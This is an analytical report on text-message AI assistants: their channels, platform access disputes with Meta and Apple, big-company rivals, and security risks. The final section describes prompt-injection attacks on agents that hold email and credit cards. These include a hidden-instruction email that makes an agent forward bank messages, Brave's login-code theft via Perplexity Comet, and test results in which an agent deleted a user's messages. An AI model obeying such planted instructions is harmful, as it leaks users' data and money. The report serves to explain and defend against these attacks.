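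If the user links a bank account, Folk can text them as soon as a charge arrives, and Pally reports that Folk finds forgotten subscriptions. The bank link is read-only, so Folk can't use it to stop the payment. Folk can open the video service's website in its own browser, but the user has to log in. After that, Folk can presumably click through the cancellation, though its help pages describe this process for bookings and don't mention cancellations.

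Poke could search the user's email for a receipt, look up how to cancel, and send a reminder before the next payment. It could also draft an email to the video service for the user to approve, but the service takes cancellations on its website, so the user would have to cancel there themselves. An Ultra subscriber might be able to hand the task to Poke Human, although Poke doesn't advertise cancellations as one of its jobs. At $199 a month, Ultra wouldn't be worth buying just to cancel a $15 subscription.

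Caddy could notice a renewal email, text the user about it and keep reminding them until they dealt with it. Its website doesn't mention logging in to other services or making phone calls, so the user would probably have to cancel the renewal themselves. Caddy describes its product in much less detail than the other companies do, so it may be able to do more.

Some companies accept cancellations only by phone. Instinct and Folk can both make the call, and Folk also waits on hold, but the company may insist on talking to the account holder. Arlo, another text-message assistant, charges 25 cents for each minute of talking and about 1.5 cents for each minute on hold, according to Pally's *The best AI assistants you can text in 2026*. At those rates, a call with 20 minutes on hold and five minutes of talking would cost $1.55, compared with about $8.30 for a person paid $20 an hour. That gives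 Poke's owner a good reason to replace Poke Human's callers with software where it can.

### Narrower rivals and close copies

Dotson counts roughly a dozen prominent agent products and names Wajo, Ollie and Poke as Instinct's closest startup rivals. Pally compares itself with 21 assistants, including those from the big technology companies. With so many similar products, some startups focus on a particular group of customers or job.

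Ollie, the family assistant, serves a whole household, which is hard for an assistant with one owner. A single-owner assistant can put a dentist's appointment in one parent's calendar, but it may have no record that the other parent has already agreed to pick up the child.

Orchid does the work of an executive assistant over iMessage. It texts a summary of the day each morning, drafts email replies and books meetings, and the user approves each step. Its founders previously made an email program called Zero, according to Y Combinator's *Orchid*. Like Caddy's founders, they moved from building their own interface to using one people already have.

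Tomo helps people keep to their goals. A user texts it a goal, such as exercising more or saving money, and it builds a tracker in a companion iPhone app. Pally cites press reports that Tomo gained 10,000 paying subscribers in three and a half months without marketing and raised $5 million in June, led by Bain Capital Ventures. At its base price of $19.99 a month, those subscribers would bring in about $2.4 million a year, though some may pay a different price. That is a small business, but its subscriber count is better evidence that ordinary people will pay for a text-message assistant than anything Instinct has published. The June investment is another sign that investors were funding these startups well before Instinct's September round.

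Other startups compete with Instinct more directly. Nikhil Gupta, a former Apple engineer, planned to launch szn, an iMessage agent with its own name, email address and phone number, in October (Blake, 2026, *Ex-Apple Engineer Launching ‘szn’ iMessage AI Agent in October*). Instinct's agent already has its own phone number and email address.

Pally is also a general assistant, and its business plan is much the same as Instinct's. It is free, intends to charge merchants a fee when people buy through it, and promises that merchants can't pay to change its recommendations. It differs from Folk mainly in how it handles messages from other people. It can manage a user's WhatsApp, LinkedIn and X inboxes and answer calls on a number the user gives out. Pally's comparisons are useful for prices and features but not for rankings, because its guide to text-message assistants, which it calls independent,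 puts Pally first.

A narrow focus protects a startup only if its product works differently. Folk has separate web pages for founders, parents, students and people with ADHD that all advertise the same assistant, and a larger rival could quickly make similar pages. Ollie would take longer to copy because one assistant has to serve several members of a household and keep some of what each person tells it private from the others.

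## Who decides whether an assistant may use iMessage, WhatsApp or SMS?

The company that runs a messaging service decides who may use it. Apple controls iMessage, Meta controls WhatsApp, and Telegram controls its own service. Mobile carriers control SMS and share control of RCS with Google. Competition authorities can overrule them, as they did when Meta tried to keep rival assistants off WhatsApp. Meta now allows those assistants in 32 countries. No comparable order seems to protect access to iMessage, which Instinct, Poke, Folk and Caddy all use.

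### SMS and RCS through the carriers

To send SMS from a rented number in the United States, an assistant's maker has to register with the carriers through its supplier, such as Twilio, giving its name and the kind of messages it plans to send. The carriers expect the maker to get each person's consent and to stop when someone replies "STOP". They ban certain subjects, including illegal drugs, and can block a sender who breaks the rules or never registered.

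Registration is cheap, and in 2025 a text sent in the US through Twilio cost a little over a cent, including the carrier's surcharge. Suppliers bill a text of more than 160 characters as two or more texts, which gives companies like alfred_ another reason to keep replies short.

To use RCS, the company must also set up a sender profile with its name and logo, and Google and the carriers must approve it before the assistant can text the public. Google has a role because it runs the system that most carriers use for RCS. On iPhones, business messages over RCS work only if the user's carrier supports them.

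SMS is probably the safest channel for an assistant to depend on. Carriers mostly don't sell assistants of their own, so they have little reason to exclude one as a competitor, though they do worry about spam. Once a user has agreed to receive texts, an assistant can send a flight warning at any hour, which WhatsApp makes much harder.

### Renting a way into iMessage

Apple offers no public interface for programs to send ordinary iMessages, so Caddy and, at first, Poke used Linq, which handles the connection to Apple's network. The assistant's messages arrive in the same kind of thread as a friend's. Linq doesn't explain how it connects to Apple's network. Its competitor Chert promises businesses that they won't have to manage devices, which suggests that some suppliers send messages through actual Macs or iPhones.

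Linq advertises "no per-message pricing", which suits an assistant that sends many short texts. It also guarantees by contract that its service will work 99.95 percent of the time. A customer might get some money back after an outage, but the contract doesn't oblige Apple to deliver messages.

This is the main weakness of the route, because the startup needs the goodwill of both the supplier and Apple. Apple can disable accounts that it suspects of sending spam, and it can change how iMessage works without anyone's consent. In December 2023 it cut off Beeper Mini, an Android app that connected to iMessage by imitating Apple's software, within days of the app's launch, and it blocked later attempts to reconnect. The comparison isn't exact, because the suppliers rent out phone numbers instead. Apple also has less reason to act against suppliers whose messages go to people with iPhones, since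 an assistant on iMessage makes an iPhone more useful. It has evidently tolerated the traffic so far, since Linq's business has kept growing.

### Apple approves Poke

Apple's official route is Apple Messages for Business, which it built to let companies answer their own customers in the Messages app. A company applies to Apple and connects through an approved supplier. The customer must start the conversation and can end the company's access by deleting the thread.

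On 4 June 2026, Poke's maker announced that Apple had approved its assistant for this channel. AppleInsider (2026) called Poke the first third-party AI agent officially available through iMessage. Apple had previously let companies automate their customer service there, but Poke's product was the conversation with the assistant itself.

Poke's approval for Apple's Messages for Business took a couple of months, according to *Poke becomes the first AI agent on Apple’s Messages for Business* (2026), from the newsletter Shopifreaks. iGeeksBlog, drawing on a TechCrunch report, says Apple required Poke's maker to identify the assistant clearly as AI, submit testimony from its messaging providers, and prove that it could offer live support when needed. The company also had to adapt the assistant to Apple's design rules, which included using Apple's own buttons and link previews.

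Apple's approval changed users' message thread with Poke more than it changed what Poke could do. AppleInsider lists domestic flight check-in, image editing, reminders and control of Sonos speakers among Poke's features, all of which depend on Poke's software and connectors rather than anything Apple added. Users did get a clear AI label, the promise of a human if something went wrong, and some assurance that Poke would not suddenly disappear from their phones, although Apple can withdraw an approval.

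Poke pays Apple a fee for each user. Co-founder von Hagen told TechCrunch that Apple would "actually make money with this, especially if it becomes really big". He did not give the amount, but Shopifreaks reports that he described it as well below what Meta charged on WhatsApp. Meta's fee for each message is highest for the heaviest users, who may be on a paid plan. Under Apple's fee, Poke may have to pay for someone on the free plan who texts twice a month, depending on how Apple counts users.

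AppleInsider expected many more agents to follow. OpenAI's Dot reached iMessage in October, and by November Linq had become an approved supplier for Messages for Business. These developments suggest that Apple has opened the channel further, but they don't prove it, because Dot could be using another route and Linq could be serving ordinary businesses.

### Telegram bots

Telegram is the easiest service to join. A developer creates a bot by messaging another bot, called BotFather, and gets an access key within minutes. Telegram doesn't review the bot first, and it charges nothing at ordinary volumes.

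A Telegram bot can't write to someone who hasn't contacted it or added it to a group, but after that it can message them unprompted until they block it. Telegram forbids spam, requires bots that sell digital services inside the app to take payment in Stars, its own currency, and can remove bots that break its rules. Poke and Folk both offer Telegram, which gives them a second channel at almost no cost. But few Americans use it as their main messaging app, so a startup in San Francisco can't fully replace iMessage with it.

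### WhatsApp shuts out general assistants

Businesses connect their software to WhatsApp through Meta's WhatsApp Business Platform. Until October 2025, its terms did not restrict AI assistants, and people could use ChatGPT, Perplexity, Poke and a smaller assistant called Luzia on WhatsApp. On 15 October, Meta published new terms that banned companies whose main product was a general-purpose assistant from 15 January 2026. Digital Watch's *Meta changes WhatsApp terms to block third-party AI assistants* observed that this left Meta's own AI without these competitors on WhatsApp.

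WhatsApp's ban on AI chatbots depends on what a business sells, so an airline can still use a language model to answer questions about baggage. According to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*, the airline can also hire an AI company to run the service, but it may not let anyone use the resulting data to improve a model, even in anonymous form. The ban does cover a general assistant that answers questions about baggage, dinner and the user's inbox.

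Meta still applies this rule wherever the law lets it. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), last updated on 15 October, allows general-purpose assistants only in markets where Meta is "legally required to permit" them. The page's list of these markets does not include the United States, Britain or India.

Even where Meta allows assistants on WhatsApp, it limits what they can send. According to Meta (2026), a business can write freely to a user only within 24 hours of that user's last message. After that, it has to pay to send a template, a message with wording fixed in advance. This is a serious restriction for an assistant that is supposed to text first. If a traveller books a flight by text on Monday and the airline cancels it on Thursday, an assistant using SMS can explain the problem and propose two alternatives. On WhatsApp, it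 may have to send a template and wait for a reply before giving details.

### How the authorities reopened it

Italy acted first. Its competition authority had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for giving Meta AI a prominent place inside WhatsApp, and in November it extended the case to the new terms. On 24 December, three weeks before the ban took full effect, it issued an interim order requiring Meta to suspend the terms pending a final decision. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) found that the terms could cause "serious and irreparable harm to competition" during the investigation.

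Meta complied by letting assistants stay on WhatsApp in Italy for a fee. From 16 February it charged $0.0691 for each reply, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. On 4 March it announced the same approach for the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). ChatAI's *Meta Lets AI Chatbots Run on WhatsApp in Europe* (2026) reports fees there of between €0.049 and €0.1323 a message, depending on the country.

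These amounts are large for a text assistant. Meta charges for each message, so an answer split into three texts costs three times as much as one sent whole. A user in Italy who received ten messages a day would have cost about $21 a month, more than Poke's $19 plan. The average Poke user exchanges fewer messages than that, but probably pays nothing.

Meta's later pricing of its own AI agent also makes the fee look high. Since August, Meta has sold businesses an agent that answers their customers on WhatsApp, and it estimates the cost at 4 to 5 cents a message, including the AI and delivery. It had charged rivals in Italy nearly 7 cents for delivery alone.

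The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, had opened its own case in December 2025. According to GDN Online, complaints from three companies prompted the case: Poke's maker, the French startup Agentik and a Spanish rival. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to step in (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). Meta then replaced the ban with a fee, but the Commission objected in April that the fee appeared to have the same effect (European Commission, 2026). Meta stopped charging in Italy and the rest of the area on 13 May.

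The formal order followed on 9 June and requires Meta to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access to WhatsApp (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Ribera named Poke among the affected assistants and said the order would last until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual revenue. Italy had closed its own case the day before the order because the EU investigation now covered Italian territory (Armellini, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*, 2026).

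Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This was misleading in June, because the order gave assistants the same price as everyone else. Meta had not charged ordinary businesses for replies within the 24-hour window since November 2024. The complaint became fairer on 1 October, when Meta began charging all other businesses for those replies. A German hotel now pays to answer a guest on WhatsApp, while an AI assistant does not.

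The Commission's full decision, published on 20 October, also rejects Meta's claims that rivals don't need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified shutting them out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The first claim is somewhat convincing for Poke, because it also works over iMessage, SMS and Telegram, but less so for assistants aimed at countries where nearly everyone uses WhatsApp. Meta's decision to readmit the same assistants once they paid weakens the technical claim, although a fee would presumably have reduced the traffic.

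### Brazil's daily fine

In Brazil, Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained to the competition authority, CADE, in November 2025. CADE's investigators suspended WhatsApp's new AI chatbot terms in January. Meta then persuaded a federal court to lift the suspension (MLex, *Meta wins ruling to lift CADE's block on WhatsApp's AI chatbot terms*), but the court later reversed itself and found the measure proportionate. CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension on 4 March.

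A week later Meta began charging assistants in Brazil too. Meta argued that CADE had only forbidden it to exclude them, and that its price was reasonable and in line with other platforms' prices. In April the tribunal ruled that the fee broke its order, since assistants had paid no fee when the order was made. It kept a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complies in full. CADE added that Meta must help the excluded assistants resume their work.

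In mid-October, Meta's price page still listed Brazil as a market where it charges the fee, though it is unclear why. If Meta kept charging and the fine accumulated without a break from late April, the total had reached about 56 million reais, or roughly $10 million, by early December. The EU could fine Meta up to 10% of its revenue, which would be over $16 billion even at the 2024 level. That difference might explain why Meta dropped the fee in Europe but not in Brazil.

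The table gives Meta's published position on 15 October 2026.

| Market | General-purpose assistants | Meta's charge for their replies |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Allowed | None since 13 May |
| 29 other countries in the European Economic Area | Allowed since 11 March | None since 13 May |
| Brazil | Allowed | A fee for each message since 11 March, despite CADE's ruling |
| Türkiye | Allowed since 15 October | None |
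| Everywhere else | Banned | – |

Brazil may soon have broader rules. *PL das big techs* (Magalhães, 2026) reported on 4 December that the lower house had passed a bill on the economic conduct of large technology companies. The Senate still has to consider it.

### Which routes do Instinct, Folk and Caddy use?

Caddy uses Linq, unless it has since moved to Apple's official channel.

Instinct hasn't explained how it reaches iMessage, but its location feature suggests that it uses an ordinary iMessage account. If so, Instinct relies on Apple's tolerance, as Linq's customers do, and may itself be a Linq customer.

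It is less clear how Instinct can operate on WhatsApp. Neely used it there from Sydney in September, but Australia is not among the countries where Meta allows general-purpose assistants on the app. Instinct may have been using an ordinary WhatsApp account, which Meta could close, or it may have an unannounced agreement with Meta.

Folk's WhatsApp service worked only "in some regions" in October, as one would expect if the company uses Meta's official interface. How Folk connects to iMessage isn't public. It can operate on Telegram without prior approval.

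### How dangerous is the dependence?

WhatsApp provides the best evidence of how quickly a platform can act. Meta gave assistants three months' notice. In most of Europe, they then lost access for eight weeks and had to pay for it for another nine. This happened even though the European Commission, which had last used interim measures in 2019, moved unusually fast. Poke kept working elsewhere, but a startup with only a few months' money and no other channel might not have survived.

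Other channels are therefore valuable, and switching is technically easy. The startup keeps the assistant's memory, connectors and saved logins on its servers, so users can continue by SMS or Telegram without setting everything up again. They can also reach Instinct by email and phone. The startup usually has the user's number, so it can text them to explain which channel the assistant has moved to.

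But users may not follow an assistant to another channel, since Lindy's and Caddy's users strongly preferred iMessage to the alternatives. If Apple cut off an assistant like these, its maker could still reach customers but might lose much of their everyday use. Building an app would still leave the maker dependent on Apple, because iPhone owners get their apps from Apple's store.

Competition law would probably help less against Apple than it did against Meta. The Commission's case depends on WhatsApp's dominant position in Europe, where iMessage is much weaker. In February 2024 the Commission decided not to apply the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms, to iMessage. The WhatsApp order also relied on Meta having closed an interface that was once open to rivals. Apple has never opened ordinary iMessage to outside programs, so a supplier like Linq would find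 that argument hard to use. Poke might have a better case if Apple approved it and later removed it.

Apple has found a way to charge assistants a fee for every user, so it has less reason to ban them. It may be more likely to raise the fee once a startup depends on the channel, or to give its own assistant abilities that it withholds from others. Instinct is particularly exposed to higher fees because its service is free. At a hypothetical $1 per user per month, 100 million users would cost it $1.2 billion a year, more than it raised in September.

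## Can the startups compete with Meta, OpenAI, Apple and Google?

The startups can still compete, but Meta and OpenAI now offer many of the features that set them apart in the summer. Meta released a free personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September, the day after Instinct announced its $1 billion round. Both agents have their own cloud computers, message users without being prompted and can make purchases. Instinct's investors presumably knew about Muse, which had been out for almost three weeks, but still valued the company at $10 billion.

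### The five large rivals

Muse has a chat interface much like a text thread, and users can name their agent and give it an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). They can reach it in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate a lower bill. Meta launched it only in the United States. Most of it is free, and people who want more can subscribe.

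OpenAI gives each user an agent called a dot, which runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model. At first it offered dots only on its more expensive plans, and Pro subscribers in Europe had to wait, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The cheapest Pro plan costs $100 a month. A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and users can also talk to it in Slack or Microsoft Teams, Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI added Dots to its $20 Plus plan, according to Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). The same day, it launched Dots in Europe and added the ability to log in to websites through a password manager, Ortiz reported in *Dots opens up* (2026). Plus subscribers in the US also got Wallet, a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

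Apple released Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, as a beta on 14 September. It can see what is on the screen, take actions inside apps and draw on personal information, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026). Apple added more languages in October. TechSpot's *Apple iOS 27 brings long-awaited Siri AI overhaul* (2026) says users can avoid Siri AI's daily limit by paying for iCloud+, Apple's storage subscription. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will launch in beta, complicated by daily usage caps* (2026) also mentions regional restrictions. Siri AI seems the least like Instinct of the five, because its main launch features help people while they are using their device, whereas Instinct can work through websites overnight.

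Google's agent, Gemini Spark, handles long jobs involving email, calendars and reports. It was first available only on the Ultra plan, which costs between $100 and $200 a month according to Begeek's *Gemini Spark sort de l’ombre, mais pas pour tout le monde* (2026). In late July Google started offering it on the $20 Pro plan in the US, as Mehrotra reported in *Gemini Spark is no longer restricted to Google’s priciest Ultra tier* (2026). Ultra subscribers elsewhere also got access, except in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria, according to Sharma's *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access* (2026).

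Grok Bot comes from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and has also used the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI. It began as an internal prototype and was released in beta on 11 August, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). Users can run several bots at once and put them in a group chat, where they pass work to one another. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) gives examples such as a bot that files refund claims and one that looks for unwanted subscriptions. Since version 1.0, released on 2 November, the bots have also suggested work without being asked, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026). By then the company had combined its subscriptions into plans costing up to $200 a month, but the price table in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) doesn't show which plans include Grok Bot.

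| Agent | Released in 2026 | Availability and price | Channels | Main abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 8 September | US at launch; free, with paid plans | Own app, web, WhatsApp | Email, travel, forms, purchases after approval |
| Dots | 29 September | US, Europe and other markets; from $20 a month | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams; iMessage and RCS for US Pro users | Websites, connected apps, purchases after approval in the US |
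| Siri AI | 14 September (beta) | Some regions and languages; free up to a daily limit | Apple devices | Actions in apps, help with what is on screen |
| Gemini Spark | Wider release 24 July | As of July, $20 a month in the US, $100–200 in most other countries | Gemini | Email, calendars, reports |
| Grok Bot | 11 August (beta), 2 November (1.0) | With a subscription | Own app, Slack, Teams | Websites, office work, some phone apps |

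### Muse and Instinct

Muse is the closest of the five to Instinct, since both are free general assistants that can shop on ordinary websites. If a user asks Muse for the trip to New York that Shinn described, it can look for flights in the browser on its cloud computer, much as Instinct does. A separate agent called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Sentinel distinguishes between reading and writing, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026), which makes sense because looking up a flight is much less risky than buying one.

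Muse then asks the user to approve the purchase. It can pay through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that hides the user's real card number behind a single-use one. Link also covers some purchases for damage, returns and later price drops, although these protections are more useful for goods such as suitcases than for airline tickets. Instinct uses a stored card and, according to Shinn, books the whole trip without coming back for approval. This is faster when Instinct chooses well, but Muse's approval step gives a traveller who would prefer the later flight a chance to say so before paying.

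The products differ most in what users can see and control. Meta shows users a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and lets them decide whether it may only read their email or also send it. Instinct keeps its settings on a website, which most people will rarely open if they do everything else by text. OpenAI has moved closer to Meta's approach by adding a screen where users can watch, stop or redirect their dot's work.

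Instinct works in both iMessage and WhatsApp, so its users don't need another app. Meta's Muse offers this too, but only in WhatsApp. Being in WhatsApp would be a great advantage in India or Brazil, where it is the usual way to send a message, but Meta launched Muse in the US, where many people use iMessage.

Instinct already offers its phone concierge, while Meta is still testing a service for Muse that uses human callers. If callers cost $20 an hour, a 20-minute call costs about $6.70. Making one such call a month for each of a million users would cost $80 million a year, which Meta could easily afford, but doing so for 100 million users would cost $8 billion. Meta will therefore probably have to charge for human calls, ration them or replace the callers with software. If Instinct's agent makes its calls itself, its service will be cheaper to expand, as long as the people who answer don't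 hang up on it.

### What reviewers found

Reviewers have generally been impressed, but their reports are better evidence of whether these agents help people than of which one is best. Ortiz, who had rarely found a good use for an agent, tapped the Dots tab in the ChatGPT app and soon began getting notifications that "honestly amazed" her, though she doesn't describe what they contained. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) describes setting up a dot at OpenAI's conference and using it more and more over the next few days.

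Early tests of Siri AI were also favourable. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported that it could answer complex questions. Viticci (2026) used it for a month and, in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, expected it to be a great success and a serious threat to OpenAI. But Viticci mainly compared it with chatbots, and answering complex questions well doesn't show that an assistant can carry out tasks such as changing a flight.

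Caplan's trial of twelve agents covers a wider range and includes finished jobs, such as Hark's Amtrak booking and the missing appointment that OpenAI's agent found. Those two tasks were different, so they don't show which agent is better. A fair test would give each agent the same errands and accounts, then count how many errands it finished, how often it asked for help and what it got wrong. For Muse and Instinct, the errands would have to include a phone call and a purchase on a website that tries to block bots.

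### Models, phones and a billion users

The large companies' first advantage is that most of them run their own models on computers they control. Meta built Muse on Muse Spark, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called the latest version "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). A startup that rents a model from OpenAI or Google pays a competitor for every task its agent performs, and that competitor can raise the price.

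Yet OpenAI ran short of computing power despite owning its model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz that OpenAI had limited Dots to Pro subscribers partly because Dots used so much computing power. In the same month, Instinct was telling users that it was at capacity. More worryingly for the startups, OpenAI then made its models more efficient and, nine weeks after the launch, could offer Dots at a fifth of the original minimum price. Instinct has also cut its costs, but it seems to have kept its waitlist.

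Unlike the other large companies, Apple used another company's models, Google's Gemini, to train the ones behind Siri AI. This suggests that a company doesn't need the best model if it controls the phone. Siri AI can see the screen and act in apps without people having to install anything or send their data to a startup.

Other companies get only part of this access. In October Grok Bot became able to use a phone's calendar, reminders, contacts and smart-home controls, with a single "Allow" button for each app. It still couldn't use iMessage, according to *Grok Bot Can Now Use Your iPhone's Apps, but Not iMessage Yet* (Blake, 2026). OpenAI has no private route into iMessage either. It sends its dots' texts through Linq, the supplier that Caddy uses, and this gives OpenAI no access to the user's other conversations. So control of the phone helps Apple and Google but does little for Meta, OpenAI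 or xAI. Apple has been slow to use this advantage. Tsai, a software developer, wrote in *Grok Bot* (2026) that it didn't seem as if Siri AI could do "all that much".

The big companies' most important advantage is probably their existing users. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's users took up Dots, 1.2 million people would be using them, about twelve times Instinct's last reported total. These users already have accounts (Ortiz needed one tap to get started), and many have spent years telling ChatGPT about themselves.

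Most of them don't pay, however, and OpenAI and Google have so far limited their agents to subscribers. That leaves room for free assistants such as Instinct, Pally and Folk, though Meta competes there too. The startups that charge are in a harder position. Poke's middle plan costs $19 a month and Tomo's costs $19.99. Someone who already pays $20 for ChatGPT now gets a dot at no extra cost, so a startup has to offer something better to keep that customer.

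It would be easy to blame Muse and Dots for the apparent slowdown in Instinct's growth that autumn, but Instinct was still limiting invitations.

### What the startups have left

Startups often point out that they have no advertising business to protect. Meta earns nearly all its money from ads, so people might reasonably worry that it will use what Muse learns from their email to sell more ads. Meta has tried to address this worry by keeping ads out of Muse and promising not to share conversations or the data on the agent's computer with its ad systems. It may still use people's interactions to train its models unless they opt out.

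The promise is also narrower than it sounds. Many online shops report their sales to Meta so it can measure whether ads worked, and Meta could presumably learn about some of Muse's purchases this way. Meta's other products follow different rules. In August, Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) reported that Meta's privacy policy allowed it to use shared data, including data from business Google accounts, to target ads.

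The startups have a real argument, but it may not win them many users. Tsai doesn't trust Meta or xAI with personal data, but expects most people to "throw caution to the wind in order to get results". Instinct's growth supports that guess, since people gave it access to their inboxes and credit cards even though its terms allow it to train on their data. Instinct has no ads, but its planned commissions would still give it a reason to favour some merchants over others.

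The freedom to combine models has been a more lasting advantage. In the first week of September alone, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all announced new models or major updates. A startup can switch to whichever model is best for each job, or use a cheap one when the job is easy, while Meta has good reason to keep using Muse Spark even if a rival overtakes it. But users see only whether the restaurant booking went through, so the freedom helps a startup most when it lowers costs, as Instinct says it has done, or when one company's models fall clearly behind.

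The claim that only an independent company will work across rival services looks much weaker than it did in the summer. A dot can connect to thousands of apps, and on 27 October OpenAI let all ChatGPT users connect Apple's iCloud mail and calendar. Grok Bot works in Gmail and Slack. Gemini Spark fits the startups' argument best, because Google has built it closely around its own office software. Independence still helps with messaging channels, because Meta keeps most general assistants off WhatsApp in the US and Muse's launch channels did not include iMessage. But Instinct can offer both WhatsApp and iMessage only as long as Meta and Apple tolerate it.

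The argument that focus helps startups compete is the hardest to test. On the day OpenAI launched Dots, its release notes listed 15 other changes, including a slide-free document editor called Pages, a meeting note-taker and a $500 subscription. Instinct has 14 employees and one product. If focus were decisive, Instinct should be pulling further ahead, but the gap has narrowed. Within about two months of launch, Dots gained texting, website logins and a wider release. OpenAI also plans to give each one an email address, which Instinct's agent already has.

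Instinct is still ahead in dealing with people other than the user. OpenAI's dot can exchange texts only with its owner, while Instinct's agent can phone a restaurant or work with three friends' agents to arrange a dinner. OpenAI's restriction is probably a precaution, since a company with 1.2 billion users has more to lose from an agent that embarrasses people than one with 100,000. Startups can therefore try riskier features first, which gives them a head start until a larger company decides those features are safe enough to copy.

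### Shops that don't want agents

All these companies also need merchants to let agents use their sites. A shop can block an agent with CAPTCHAs or by refusing visits from data centres, where cloud computers run. It can also sue, as Amazon did in November 2025. The defendant was Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent posed as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer.

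In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The judge reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. If other courts agree, any merchant could demand that Instinct stop logging in to its website, even when the user has supplied the password.

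Large companies would get shops' permission more easily. A shop that depends on Instagram ads or visitors from Google has a reason to stay on good terms with Meta and Google. Meta is also preparing to let Muse pay with Shop Pay, the Shopify checkout service that many online shops already use. Instinct has much less to offer shops. Americans spend over $1 trillion a year in online shops, so even if all of Instinct's $1 billion in annual purchases went to those shops, it would be less than 0.1 percent of that spending.

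A merchant that can block an agent can also charge it for access, or at least refuse to pay a commission. Amazon has good reason to do so, because brands pay it to show ads to shoppers, and an agent doesn't look at ads. Airlines may object too. Southwest and Ryanair have both gone to court against websites that sold their tickets without permission. Hotels are more likely to cooperate, so how much Instinct can earn from travel commissions may depend on what share of its bookings are for hotels.

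## What can go wrong when an assistant holds your email and credit card?

An assistant with access to someone's email and credit card can do harm in four ways. An outsider can trick it with instructions hidden in an email or on a web page. It can make a mistake without being tricked. The company that runs it can misuse or leak what it knows. It can also read messages from people who never signed up for it. These risks are hard to remove because they come from the access that makes the assistant useful, as Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, pointed out in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026).

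### Instructions hidden in an email

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions in text that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. It works because a language model receives the user's request, the notes about the user and any emails the agent has opened all as text. Developers train models to obey the user and treat the rest as information, but training doesn't guarantee that models will always do so.

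Suppose the traveller going to New York has asked an assistant to watch for flight changes. An attacker sends an email that looks like a notice from the airline. It also contains a request, in white letters on a white background, to forward the last ten messages from the traveller's bank to an outside address. A person would see only the notice, but the agent reads both, and if it mistakes the hidden request for part of its job, it forwards the messages. The traveller doesn't have to open the email, because a proactive assistant reads new mail by itself.

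In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, content from outsiders and a way to send information out, which can let an attacker steal data through an AI agent. An agent that can't send anything might still produce a misleading summary of private email, but it can't leak the inbox, and one with no access to private data has little to leak. A text-message assistant needs all three to be useful, and a stored credit card lets an attacker steal money as well as information.

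Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave demonstrated such an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser in August 2025. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, requested a login code, fetched the code from the user's Gmail and posted both under the comment, where an attacker could have used them to take over the account. Brave competes with Perplexity, but it published the steps. Shinn says Instinct's agent also fetches login codes from the user's email, as a convenience.

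### How often do the attacks work?

Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025 with 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without extra protection and 11.2 percent with it. In one case, the unprotected agent deleted the user's messages without asking, after reading an email that said this was necessary for security reasons. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a program that adapted its attacks succeeded about 1 percent of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The company said this was still a meaningful risk.

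Attackers can send the same malicious email to every user of an assistant. If 100,000 people used the assistant and one email in a hundred worked, a single mailing would compromise 1,000 inboxes.

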